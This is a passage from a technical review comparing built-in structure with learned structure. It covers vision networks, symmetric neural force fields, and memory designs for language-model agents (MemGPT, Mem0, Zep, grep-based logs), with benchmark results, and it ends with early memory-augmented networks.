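| ResNet-18, from scratch, with augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

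On the two CIFAR collections, the pretrained fully connected network beat the convolutional one, which shows that scale can make up for the absence of both locality and weight sharing. But the fully connected network had ten times as many weights, and it had seen about 240 times as many different pictures as the 50,000 in each CIFAR training set. Neither multiple precisely measures the value of the built-in structure, because the extra pictures came from a different collection.

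On ImageNet, the fully connected network remained far behind ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 had the advantage of using the images at their original resolution. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that the network had trouble finding objects in ImageNet because they are often off-centre. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image added about eight points on ImageNet, but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100, where objects are usually centred. This fits the idea that a network without weight sharing has to learn each object again at every position.

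Augmentation mattered even with 12 million pictures. A network with 74 million weights reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10 when pretrained without augmentation, less than the 75.4% reached by a network trained only on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Pretraining with augmentation raised the larger dataset's result to 91.5% and made the network's first-layer weights more local. Random crops and flips therefore supplied some of the prior that the network lacked, and 12 million pictures did not replace them.

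Bachmann and colleagues also found that the part of the error above its floor fell as a power of the computing used, with an exponent of 0.12, 0.25 or 0.35 depending on the test collection. At 0.35, halving that part of the error takes about seven times the computing, and at 0.12 it takes more than 300 times. On CIFAR-100, the exponent was about 0.35 for data when data were the bottleneck, and about 1 for the number of weights when that was the bottleneck. With a hundred times the computing, it was therefore best to train a network only five times as large on about 20 times as many pictures, whereas language models do best when both grow equally. Fully connected networks have a weak prior, which should make them need more data, as they did here.

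The study doesn't show whether fully connected networks eventually overtake convolutional ones. Bachmann and colleagues did not train convolutional networks over the same range of budgets, so there is no convolutional exponent to compare with. They expected any crossover to need data on the scale used for vision transformers, which was too much for their single GPU.

### Models of the visual cortex converge

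Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 vision networks with many architectures and a wide range of scales, but used a different measure of success. They tested how well each network predicts activity in the brains of people and macaques looking at pictures. They used eight sets of recordings, which ranged from electrodes in single brain areas to scans of blood flow. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the recorded responses from the activity of one of its layers. A network's alignment is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to new pictures, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

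After minimal pretraining, CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain, had high alignment, while vision transformers lagged. With more pretraining, the gaps between architectures narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Networks trained with very different amounts of computation reached similar alignment. Adding training images improved alignment more than adding weights did.

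These results agree with the 2020 crossover, although they measure alignment with the brain rather than accuracy. But the alignment curves that Gokce and colleagues fitted rise towards a ceiling. If all architectures approach the same ceiling, the gaps between them must close, whatever their exponents are. The ceiling may reflect a limit to how brain-like a network becomes by learning to recognise objects. It is not simply noise in the recordings, since further training on brain data raised alignment beyond it. The study is therefore good evidence that architecture matters most when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that structure brings no lasting advantage.

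### Force fields, where the advantage grows

A study of molecules suggests the opposite. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the forces between atoms, but exact quantum calculations are slow. A neural force field is a network that learns to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays exactly the same and the forces rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network or leave the network to learn it.

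In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) describe the usual expectation that architecture changes only the multiplier A and that large models can learn symmetries for themselves. They tested this by training four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, with about 920 million atoms in all, showing each network every molecule once. In all four, an atom updates its state by collecting messages from nearby atoms, so a form of locality and weight sharing was built in. All four also used relative positions, so shifting a whole molecule did not change their inputs. They differed mainly in how they handled rotation.

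The plain network is an unconstrained message-passing network that receives the raw direction from each atom to its neighbours and has to learn what rotation does. EGNN keeps, for each atom, a set of arrows that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, and considers up to four atoms at a time. eSEN uses more complex geometric quantities that also rotate in a known way. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each kind at many sizes on the same type of GPU and fitted the error to a sum of two power laws, one in the number of weights and one in the amount of data. They fitted a separate curve to the lowest error at each computing budget.

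| Network | Built-in rotational structure | Data exponent | Weights exponent | Computing exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Higher-order quantities | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

When data are the limit, the plain network needs about nine times as many molecules to halve its error, while eSEN needs two and a half times as many. When computing is the limit, the plain network needs about 130 times as much and eSEN less than six times. On the fitted curves, the plain network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's after 10^15 arithmetic operations and 4.4 times after 10^17. Symmetric networks such as eSEN often use GPUs less efficiently, so counting operations could overstate their advantage, but the gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time.

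They then tried to give the plain network the same knowledge in other ways. One method penalized inconsistent answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly improved the data exponent but worsened the weights exponent, left the computing exponent unchanged and took six times as much computing. Another method trained the network for 100 passes on 1% of the molecules, randomly rotating them as augmentation. The rotations prevented overfitting and restored the original exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew with computing. Averaging the trained network's answers over many rotations brought a small improvement that soon levelled off. Building the symmetry into the architecture raised the computing exponent, but neither the penalty nor the augmentation did.

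The result has several weak points:

- The largest eSEN network had 3.7 million weights and the largest plain one 79 million, so eSEN's exponents rest on a narrow range of sizes.
- The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN although it has no arrows, probably because it considers four atoms at a time, so part of the gain may come from richer geometric information.
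- All training took place on single GPUs. Nobody knows whether the exponents hold at a hundred times the scale.
- Rotation has only three degrees of freedom, far fewer than the positions of all the atoms. Removing three dimensions from the problem can't easily explain such a large change in exponent, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say that a theory is missing.

Repeating the experiment on a more varied set of 4 million molecules, including metal complexes and biomolecules, gave a similar gap between the plain network and eSEN. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite work by Brehmer and colleagues on a different geometric task, in which networks without built-in symmetry matched symmetric ones when given data augmentation and enough computing power. So the finding may not extend to every problem with rotational symmetry.

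### Why the two fields may differ

The most plausible explanation is that a molecule's symmetry is exact, while a photograph's is only approximate. Rotating a molecule never changes its energy, so building this rule into a network does it no harm, however much data it has. A shifted photograph usually shows the same object, but photographers centre their subjects, the sky tends to be at the top, and an object's perspective changes as it moves across the frame. Locality is only approximate too. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, where neighbouring pixels don't help to predict one another. With enough data, a flexible network can learn the exceptions that a convolutional one has to work around.

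The measures of success also differ. An image classifier only has to rank the right label first, and small inconsistencies between its responses to a picture and a shifted copy rarely change the label. A force field has to predict a continuous quantity, and its error has no visible lower limit, so even small violations of the symmetry matter. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring vision networks on a task with exact answers, or by adding noise to the molecular energies to limit how low the error can go, but none of the experiments described here does either.

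In both fields, every competitive network has a good deal of built-in structure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried an ordinary transformer with no locality, which received the atoms' coordinates as plain numbers. It stopped improving early in training, before it had learned the task properly. They did not find out whether a better training recipe would have fixed this, as DeiT's did for images.

### What vision systems use today

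Large vision systems now mostly use transformers. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights that learns without labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *DINOv3*, including which priors remain at this scale.

DINOv3 still cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each, which is a convolution whose window moves 16 pixels at a time. Its position codes are more structured than those of the first vision transformers in 2020, which learned a separate code for each location. DINOv3 adjusts attention according to the relative position of two patches, so the layout of the grid is built in. During training, the team randomly stretches and shrinks the coordinates so that the network can handle pictures of different sizes and shapes.

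Training relies more on augmentation than in earlier systems because there are no labels. The program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, and training rewards the network for producing consistent outputs for them. This builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves or appears at a different size.

The choice of training images is also a prior. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used an earlier model to pick a balanced set of 1.7 billion. They added images similar to those in standard test sets, along with some public datasets. In short training runs, this mixture gave 87.0% accuracy on photographs of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for the raw images. On ImageNet the difference was smaller, 87.2% against 84.8%.

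The training also showed that scale can damage locality. DINOv3's accuracy in classifying whole pictures kept rising throughout training, but its ability to label individual regions peaked after about 200,000 steps and then declined. In the largest network, it fell below its early level. The features of a patch had become less specific to that patch and more like a summary of the whole picture. The team added a training goal, Gram anchoring, which compares every pair of patches in a picture and keeps their similarities close to those in an earlier version of the network. Performance on regions recovered within 10,000 steps. The new training goal restored a spatial prior that longer training had weakened, without any change to the architecture.

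Convolution is still used in smaller models. Few users can run a model with 6.7 billion weights, so the team trained smaller networks to imitate it, including transformers and ConvNeXt convolutional networks. Other researchers build on the transformer versions. For example, *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) adds a small module to them to estimate depth from a single photograph.

Convolutional networks can still perform best when there are few training images. In *Why Convolution Still Matters*, Kulkarni and Hossain (2026) trained four networks on 4,012 satellite images of the Greenland Ice Sheet, in seven classes such as open water, buried lakes and textured ice, and tested them on another 888.

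| Network | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, 2012 | 91.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Convolutional, 2022 | 90.0% |
| CoAtNet-0 | Convolution and attention | 87.0% |
| Swin-Tiny | Attention within small windows | 84.8% |

AlexNet's lead over ConvNeXt is about 11 test images, too few to separate them. Its lead over Swin is about 57 images, well beyond chance, but the training may explain part of it. All four networks used the same learning rate, and the only augmentation was mirroring the images. DeiT had shown that transformers lose several points without strong augmentation. The convolutional networks also received slightly larger images. A lack of locality can't explain Swin's poor result, because Swin compares patches only within small windows. The comparison is better evidence of what a scientist with a few thousand images and one standard training recipe can expect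 than of the value of convolution itself.

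## Agents with memory outside the model

The systems in this section store their memory as text or database records, and the model's weights do not change while the agent works. The developer of such an agent, like a scientist with a few thousand satellite images, must decide how much structure to build in and how much to leave to a general learner. The developer does not know in advance which details of the agent's history a later step will need. A program that builds a designed memory chooses which details to keep ahead of time, while a model with a raw log searches for them when a step requires them.

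### How the designs write, store and read

Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that she lives in Berlin, and in June that she has moved to Lisbon. In September she asks where she was living in February.

The simplest design keeps the full history in the context window, and the model processes all of it for each answer. Both of the user's messages are there, so a capable model can work out that the answer is Berlin. But answers become slow well before the history outgrows the window. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured about 38 seconds per question for a history of some 360,000 tokens (fragments of text a few characters long).

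With compaction, the agent writes a summary when the window is nearly full, and the program restarts the model with only the original task and that summary. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, instruct the model to include its main findings and their sources, the candidate answers, the approaches that failed and the next steps. The assistant's summary might well contain Lisbon and leave out Berlin. Small changes of wording can also lose information. In an example from An's *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user asks a programming assistant to use type hints everywhere, and the summary records that the user prefers type hints, dropping "everywhere". In artificial conversations with planted facts of this kind, a memory that relied on summaries reproduced 14% of the answers exactly, compared with 91% for one that retrieved the original wording.

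*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) combines compaction with a searchable store. Its design is based on paging, in which an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. The context window holds fixed instructions, a notepad of limited size that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, the system keeps a database of every message and an archive for anything else the model chooses to save.

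When the window is about 70% full, the program inserts a warning so the model can copy important details to the notepad or the archive. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of old messages, for example half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from them and the previous summary. The removed messages stay in the database. If the model needs one, it calls a search function, and the program puts the results back in the queue.

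In one of the group's tests, the model had to answer a specific question about one of five earlier chats. GPT-4 got 32.1% right on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. But GPT-4 alone saw only a summary of the chats, while MemGPT could search the chats themselves, so the result mostly shows the value of keeping the original text. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that paging mistakes are hard to notice, because removing the wrong record produces a slightly worse answer and no error message.

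*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores short facts instead of messages. A language model receives each new pair of messages, usually one from the user and the assistant's reply, along with a summary of the conversation so far and the ten preceding messages. It extracts facts to keep, such as "lives in Lisbon". For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar facts already in the store by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. To answer a question, the program retrieves the facts whose embeddings are closest to the question's and puts them in the window.

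In the example, the model would probably delete "lives in Berlin" in June, and the store would no longer contain the answer to the question about February. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores the facts as a graph and marks outdated ones as invalid instead of deleting them. They reported that, compared with processing the whole conversation, the basic version cut the response time of the slowest queries by 91% and token costs by more than 90%. Processing the whole conversation was still more accurate in their evaluation, at 72.9% against 66.9%, according to figures that An quotes.

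Zep (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) makes time part of the structure. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes its three layers as the raw messages, the people, things and facts that a language model extracts from them, and summaries of clusters of related items. Each fact links two items, as in "user – lives in – Berlin", and has four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system retired the record. In June, the Berlin fact gets an end date but stays in the graph, so the September question has an answer. Zep finds facts by combining embeddings, keyword search and following links in the graph, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Zep's *Context Graph overview* adds that each fact links back to the messages it came from.

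The remaining design is a raw log with search. GrepMem, built by Yang and colleagues, appends every message, tool call and result to a plain text file and never edits it. The model can search the file for a pattern of characters, much as programmers do with the command grep. For the September question, it might search for "live" or "moved", find both messages and put them in order. Nobody has to predict in June that the February message will matter, but the model has to guess which words the user used. Coding agents work in a similar way if given the history as a file, because they already have tools for searching files.

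### One conversation, seven methods and three models

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) compared most of these designs on one conversation from LoCoMo, a standard set of ten long artificial conversations between two people. The conversation has 419 turns in 19 sessions and comes with 152 questions. Peng ran every method with GPT-4o-mini, a weak older model, GPT-6 Luna, a stronger one, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three. The methods were full context, Mem0, Zep, BM25 and three coding agents (Pi, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code), which received the conversation as a file. BM25 is a classical search-engine formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. Costs are at list prices and include building the store and answering all 152 questions.

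| Method | What the model sees | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Opus 5.5 | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation | 74 | 92 | 95 | $18 |
| BM25 | 8 best turns and their neighbours | 74 | 82 | 90 | $2 |
| Mem0 | 200 best facts | 78 | 80 | 95 | $37 |
| Zep | 20 best links in the graph | 43 | 51 | 87 | $7 |
| Pi | Whatever it looks up | 63 | 91 | 99 | $7 |
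| Codex | Whatever it looks up | 28 | 88 | 98 | $25 |
| Claude Code | Whatever it looks up | 29 | 91 | 97 | $28 |

Mem0 beat full context only with GPT-4o-mini, and only by about six questions. It scored 12 points lower than full context with GPT-6 Luna and tied with it on Opus 5.5. Switching to a stronger model was also cheaper than adding Mem0. GPT-6 Luna with the whole conversation in its context window scored 92% for a total of 29 cents, while GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 scored 78% for about 76 cents.

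Most of Mem0's cost came from building the store. With every model, building it cost more than answering all 152 questions with full context: $0.56 against $0.43 for GPT-4o-mini, $0.45 against $0.29 for GPT-6 Luna, and $25.88 against $17.84 for Opus 5.5. Each question then cost less with Mem0, so it would have become cheaper overall than full context after 372 questions with GPT-4o-mini, 545 with GPT-6 Luna and 596 with Opus 5.5. With Opus 5.5, Mem0 would never have become cheaper than Pi, which had nothing to build and also cost less per question (4.6 cents against 7.4).

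The coding agents needed a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, Codex opened the conversation file for only about three-quarters of the questions and Claude Code almost never opened it, so they often answered from the question alone. A fixed retrieval step such as BM25 gives the model relevant text whether or not the model would have searched for it.

With Opus 5.5, the three agents scored highest, but mainly because they had more information. In this conversation, 116 turns share a photo, and LoCoMo's file contains a caption for each. The agents could search the whole file, including the captions, while the other methods received only the text of the turns. On the 64 questions whose evidence is in a turn with a photo, Pi scored 98% and full context 89%. On the other 88 questions, where Pi and full context had the same information, Pi scored 100%, and full context, Mem0, Codex and Claude Code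 each scored 99%. Pi and full context differed by only one answer on those questions, so Pi's real advantage was that it cost less than half as much. The only answer Pi got wrong in the whole test was to a question with an incorrect answer key, about a painting that the other speaker had shared.

### What the writer leaves out

Mem0 and Zep use a language model to write the store and again to answer from it. Peng tested the two roles separately by having each model also answer from stores the others had written. On the Zep graph written by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini scored 43%, GPT-6 Luna 43% and Opus 5.5 45%. On the graph written by Opus 5.5, they scored 66%, 71% and 87%, respectively. Using a stronger model to answer barely made up for what GPT-4o-mini had left out of its graph.

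The effect was milder with Mem0. Opus 5.5 scored 95% on facts it had extracted itself and 84% on facts extracted by GPT-4o-mini, which scored 78% on those same facts. A strong writer also helped a weak reader, as GPT-4o-mini scored 89% on the facts Opus 5.5 had extracted but only 74% with the whole conversation. This is an argument for designed memory, although writing that store cost $25.88. A stronger model was not always a better writer. GPT-6 Luna scored 83% on GPT-4o-mini's facts and 80% on its own, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

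Peng ran each combination once, on one conversation, with a lenient grader and default settings for Mem0 and Zep, so differences of a few questions mean little. The conversation is only about 29,000 tokens and fits in every model's context window, so it is a good test of whether designed memory beats plain reading when both are possible. It doesn't test what happens when a conversation is too long to fit.

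The seven methods also differ in what they store, how they search and how much text they pass on. An compared two versions of one system that differed only in how they stored conversations. Both used the same search method and the same answering model, GPT-4o. One version cut conversations into pieces of about 512 characters and kept them word for word. In the other, GPT-4o-mini extracted facts, decisions, events and similar information, each with a short quotation from the source. The version that kept the original text scored 43.9% on 699 LoCoMo questions, compared with 28.0% for the version that used extraction. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions that each come with about 115,000 tokens of chat history, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%.

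Extracted facts are shorter than passages, so the model received less text in the fact version, but giving it four times as many facts raised the LoCoMo score by only 1.2 points. Storing single sentences word for word, each about as long as a fact, scored 5.7 points higher than storing facts. Some of the loss therefore comes from cutting the history into small units, but more comes from rewriting it. An also deleted random words from the original passages, and accuracy fell steadily from 43.9% with the full text to 9.0% with a fifth of it.

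These results look worse for extraction than Peng's, where Mem0 with a strong writer scored no lower than full context. This is probably partly because Peng's Mem0 retrieved more facts. It passed on up to 200 from a 419-turn conversation, likely a large share of the store, while the limit in An's main test was 15. Changing the extractor did not close the gap. Using a Claude model in both roles raised the scores to 53.9% for the text and 33.2% for the facts, a slightly wider gap. However, An's extraction scheme is only one of many, and a scheme that stays closer to the original wording should lose less.

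### Training a small model to search its history

The coding agents failed with GPT-4o-mini largely because the model did not use its tools, and training can change that. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, under five memory strategies. Each time, they used the same 4,000 training tasks and a context window of only 32,768 tokens.

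One strategy kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. Another, masking, replaced old tool results with a short placeholder. The third summarised and restarted, the fourth copied MemGPT, and the fifth was GrepMem. The tests covered three kinds of work:

- In the research test, the agent had to answer three difficult questions in one session by searching 100,000 documents.
- AMA-Bench asks about recordings of other agents' work, which the model either searched as a file or received piece by piece before seeing the questions.
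- ContextBench feeds the model between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and then asks 24 questions, either for exact values or about entries in a log, including how many meet some condition.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Strategy | Research | AMA-Bench, file | AMA-Bench, stream | ContextBench, values | ContextBench, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history until the window is full | 0.2 | 38.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
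| Masking | 34.8 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| Summarising | 38.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 39.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

GrepMem scored 95–97% on ContextBench, while summarising or masking scored at most 21%, but the benchmark suits a complete log unusually well. Each value ends in a random string that the answer must reproduce, and no summary can hold thousands of those. The MemGPT-style agent also had a searchable copy of everything and did slightly better than GrepMem on the values.

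It did much worse on the logs, and the search tools probably explain much of the difference. The MemGPT-style tool looked for fixed text and counted whole batches of records, while GrepMem's tool accepted patterns and could count matching lines, which is close to what the log questions require. Training also raised GrepMem's accuracy on the logs from 75.0% to 95.3%. About 15% of the training tasks were artificial streams like those in ContextBench.

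GrepMem gained much less on AMA-Bench, where all the strategies except keeping the full history scored within about two points of one another. Many of its questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. In the streamed version, GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summarising for a gain of 0.9 points.

Its 8.8-point lead over summarising on the research test is less reliable than it looks, because scores moved by several points between checkpoints and the size of the lead depends on the checkpoint chosen. Before training, summarising was ahead by 45.2% to 40.9%. Summarising's score then fell during training, but it was still 42.9% at the second-to-last checkpoint.

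GrepMem still has a fair amount of structure. It relies on compaction to keep working, with instructions about what the summary should contain. The program labels each log entry with its turn and the tool that produced it, and the search tool returns matches a page at a time, with the surrounding lines. GrepMem leaves out embeddings, an index and any advance decision about which facts to extract.

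### Training agents to keep their own files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) also used no special search tool in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the same family, a command line and a folder that lasted for the whole task. The agent could create, search and rewrite files with ordinary commands. Each time the program cleared its context, the agent had to update one short file recording its progress, and it could keep any other files.

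The group trained the model on four kinds of task together: shopping over six linked sessions, repairing software, answering research questions and developing machine-learning models. The group rewarded the model only for success at the task. The table shows success rates on 128 new tasks of each kind.

| Method | Shopping | Software | Research | Machine learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
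| Untrained, with files | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Untrained, with Mem0 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| Trained, with special memory tools | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Trained, with compaction | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained, with files | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

Training made a much bigger difference than the form of the memory. Mem0 added two points to the untrained model, whereas training with files added 37. Files, the best method, beat compaction, the second best, by about 33 of 512 tasks, most of them in machine learning and software.

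The agent with six special memory tools tried one in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the model had learned before they began training it. They found that, before this training, the model gave higher probability to the text of file commands than to calls to the special tools for storing, finding, revising and removing information. Giving the file tool an unfamiliar name barely changed this, so the name is not the reason. The model had presumably seen a great deal of code and very few calls to any particular memory tool. A memory system that fits this prior in the starting weights needs less training than one that does not.

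Blanking the saved files at the first change of context lowered average success by 14.1 points. A model trained with only the compulsory progress file reached 41.8%, less than the model trained with compaction, so the advantage came from the freedom to keep other files. By the last quarter of training, the agent stored, retrieved and used information in those files in 20.9% of tasks, up from 8.0% in the first quarter. These results concern memory within one task, and different tests are needed to show whether files help over a long series of tasks.

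### Where designed memory has its best chance

Designed memory should be most useful when the history is too long to read, when many questions are about the same history, when the model is weak, or when facts change over time.

An agent can't use full context when its history is longer than the window, and full context scored zero in such cases on ContextBench. The agent then needs a store, but the store can hold the original text. Retrieval can also beat full context when the history fits in the window. On LongMemEval-S, An's system answered 67.4% of questions correctly from retrieved passages. The LongMemEval paper had reported 60.6% for the same model with the whole history in its window, though with a different grader.

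Whether full context or retrieval works better depends on the model. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared the two on the same benchmark. Full context scored 14 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and there was no significant difference with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude Sonnet, retrieval scored 31 points higher, because the model often replied that it could not find information that was in its context window.

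The strongest practical case for memory outside the model is answering many questions about one history. Omri and colleagues found that Mem0 needed less than a tenth of a second per question, while putting the full history in context took about 38 seconds. Mem0 processes the history in advance, which suits a service that must answer quickly and often. But other ways of preparing a history can use far less energy. When the same group ran everything on a local GPU with Qwen3-32B, building Mem0's store for one history of about 360,000 tokens used 1,050 kilojoules, while building BM25's word index used 32 joules. Over 300 questions on five such histories, BM25 answered 47.0% correctly and Mem0 32.0%.

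BM25 also had the highest average score among the ten systems on the wider benchmark, at 55.8%, partly because exact matching works well on many of the tasks. On the harder categories, which require combining facts or reasoning about time, the gap narrowed or reversed. Mem0 was still faster there, at about 2.2 seconds per question against 7.4, so a developer who values speed over accuracy may prefer it.

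That reason weakens if the history keeps growing. Omri and colleagues replayed a series of sessions that arrived five seconds apart. The systems that use a language model to write to memory fell behind and answered from stores that lacked one or more recent sessions, while BM25 updated its index in about a millisecond. In systems such as Letta, the successor of MemGPT, the model itself manages the store, and the number of tokens used to build it grew faster than the history.

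Weak models do need help, but simple retrieval seems to be enough. In Peng's test with GPT-4o-mini, BM25 equalled full context at a tenth of the price per question and came within four points of Mem0. Wang compared Mem0 with plain retrieval on 88 LongMemEval-S questions, also with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 scored 72.7%, against 61.4% for retrieval with a small free embedding model. With a better embedding model, and nothing else changed, plain retrieval reached 73.9%. Mem0's apparent advantage had come from the embedding model rather than the memory design. Mem0 also needed about two hours and more than a thousand language model calls for each history, at 50 times the cost.

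*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) tested a model with seven billion weights and also found that searching the stored turns by embedding worked best. On LoCoMo, this search found the right passage 57% of the time, while recent-message windows, summaries and a graph almost never did. A simple language-processing program built the graph, rather than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about graphs like Zep's. A weak model can also be bad at writing memories. Omri and colleagues found that MIRIX, which sorts information into several kinds of memory through strictly formatted tool calls, failed completely when a model with 1.7 billion weights built the store.

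Mem0's delete operation and Zep's dates are meant to handle new information that contradicts old, but there is little evidence on whether they help. On the LongMemEval-S questions about facts that had changed, Wang found that full context scored 72% and plain retrieval 63%, which leaves room for a memory that tracks which fact is current. Wang did not test Mem0 on those questions because of the cost of running it. In An's test, extracted facts scored 69.4% on changed facts and the original text scored 77.8%. With 72 questions, that gap could be chance, and it was the smallest for any type of answerable question. In Peng's test, Zep scored below full context on the questions about time with all three models, although there were only 37 of these questions and most asked when something happened.

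Extraction did clearly better in one of An's experiments, which used artificial conversations. Each planted fact matched one of the categories the extractor looked for, and each question required combining two or three facts. The extracted store led to correct answers on 81.0% of the questions, compared with 24.5% to 55.5% for the versions that kept the original text. The proofs about convolution are similar, because their designers chose tasks that fitted the network's structure exactly. A company that knows its agent will only ever need, say, order numbers and delivery dates is in a similar situation.

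With extracted facts, the system also correctly refused more of the questions that had no answer, 15.0% compared with 6.5% for the original text, though both rates are poor. An recommends adding extracted facts to the original text instead of replacing it. A store with both scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, not significantly different from the 43.9% for the text alone. Zep follows this principle by linking facts to their source messages, but the default search in Peng's test returned only the facts.

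### Memory designs found by automated search

In vision, Neyshabur's β-LASSO gave a fully connected network a preference for few connections, and the network learned local filters from images. The counterpart for agents is to let a program search for the memory design. *MemEvolve* (2025) does this with EvolveLab, a shared codebase that expresses many existing memory systems in one design space. The search changes the memory's architecture based on how well agents perform with it, and the stored experience changes too. A later benchmark, *EvoMemBench* (2026), describes the method as adapting the memory's structure when the tasks change.

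The designs the search found gave the agent more control over its memory, organised the memory in a hierarchy and stored information at several levels of abstraction. Raw logs and files also give the agent more control, while MemGPT and Zep have hierarchy and abstraction built in by hand. The search therefore supports some of the structure that designers had chosen, but it also shifts decisions from the designer to the model.

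The search for memory designs is only partly comparable to β-LASSO. The penalty in β-LASSO built in nothing about the pixel grid, but people defined the space of memory designs after years of building such systems, and the search may favour hierarchies because that space has many of them. Peng also objects that whatever the search finds is still fixed before the question arrives. An informative test would include a plain log with a search tool among the options and repeat the search with weaker and stronger models, to see whether the winning designs become simpler as the models improve.

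## Memory built into the network

Every agent described so far keeps its memory outside the network, whose weights stay fixed. Developers can also build memory into the network and train it to use that memory. Researchers have tried this for decades, and one of the results, attention, is now part of almost every large language model. Some newer designs also update part of the weights while people use the model.

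### From a fixed state to a trainable store

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, which is a list or table of numbers of fixed size. At step t it combines the old state with the new item x(t) to get a new state, and then computes its output from that state:

M(t) = f(M(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = g(M(t), x(t))

A recurrent network uses the same weights in f and g at every step, much as a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position. But the state has to hold all the information needed later, however long the sequence is.

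In one simple kind of memory, the network computes a key vector k and a value vector v for each item, multiplies them into a table, and adds the table to its state. After two items, the state is M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ. To look up v₁, the network multiplies the state by k₁ and gets v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁). If the keys have length one and are perpendicular, k₁·k₁ is 1 and k₂·k₁ is 0, so the answer is exactly v₁. But at most d keys can be perpendicular to each other in d dimensions. Once the network has stored more than d pairs, some keys must overlap, and the answers contain traces of other values. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) calls this memory overflow. Recurrent designs reduce it by shrinking the state a little at each step, so that old items fade, or by subtracting the value the state already holds for a key before writing the new one.

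In 2014, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of the AI company DeepMind gave a network a separate memory that it could learn to use. Their Neural Turing Machine consists of a controller network and a table of memory slots. To read, the controller produces a key and averages the slots, weighting each by how well it matches the key, much as attention does. It writes with the same kind of weighting, erasing part of what a slot holds and adding something new, and it can also shift its focus to neighbouring slots. These operations are smooth, so backpropagation can train the controller to use the memory from examples alone.

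One of the tasks was to copy a random sequence. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, the machine copied much longer ones fairly well. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps, failed on sequences only a little longer than 20. The task favoured the machine because copying suits a store with numbered slots.

DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) also kept track of which slots were free and in what order it had filled them. Its designers trained it on random graphs, fed in one link at a time, to follow a route or find the shortest path. It could then do the same on a map of the London Underground. It followed routes with 98.8% accuracy in the last stage of training, while the best LSTM reached 37% in the first stage, after almost two million examples. But both of DeepMind's machines had to process a sequence step by step, which made them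 slow to train, and neither became standard for language.

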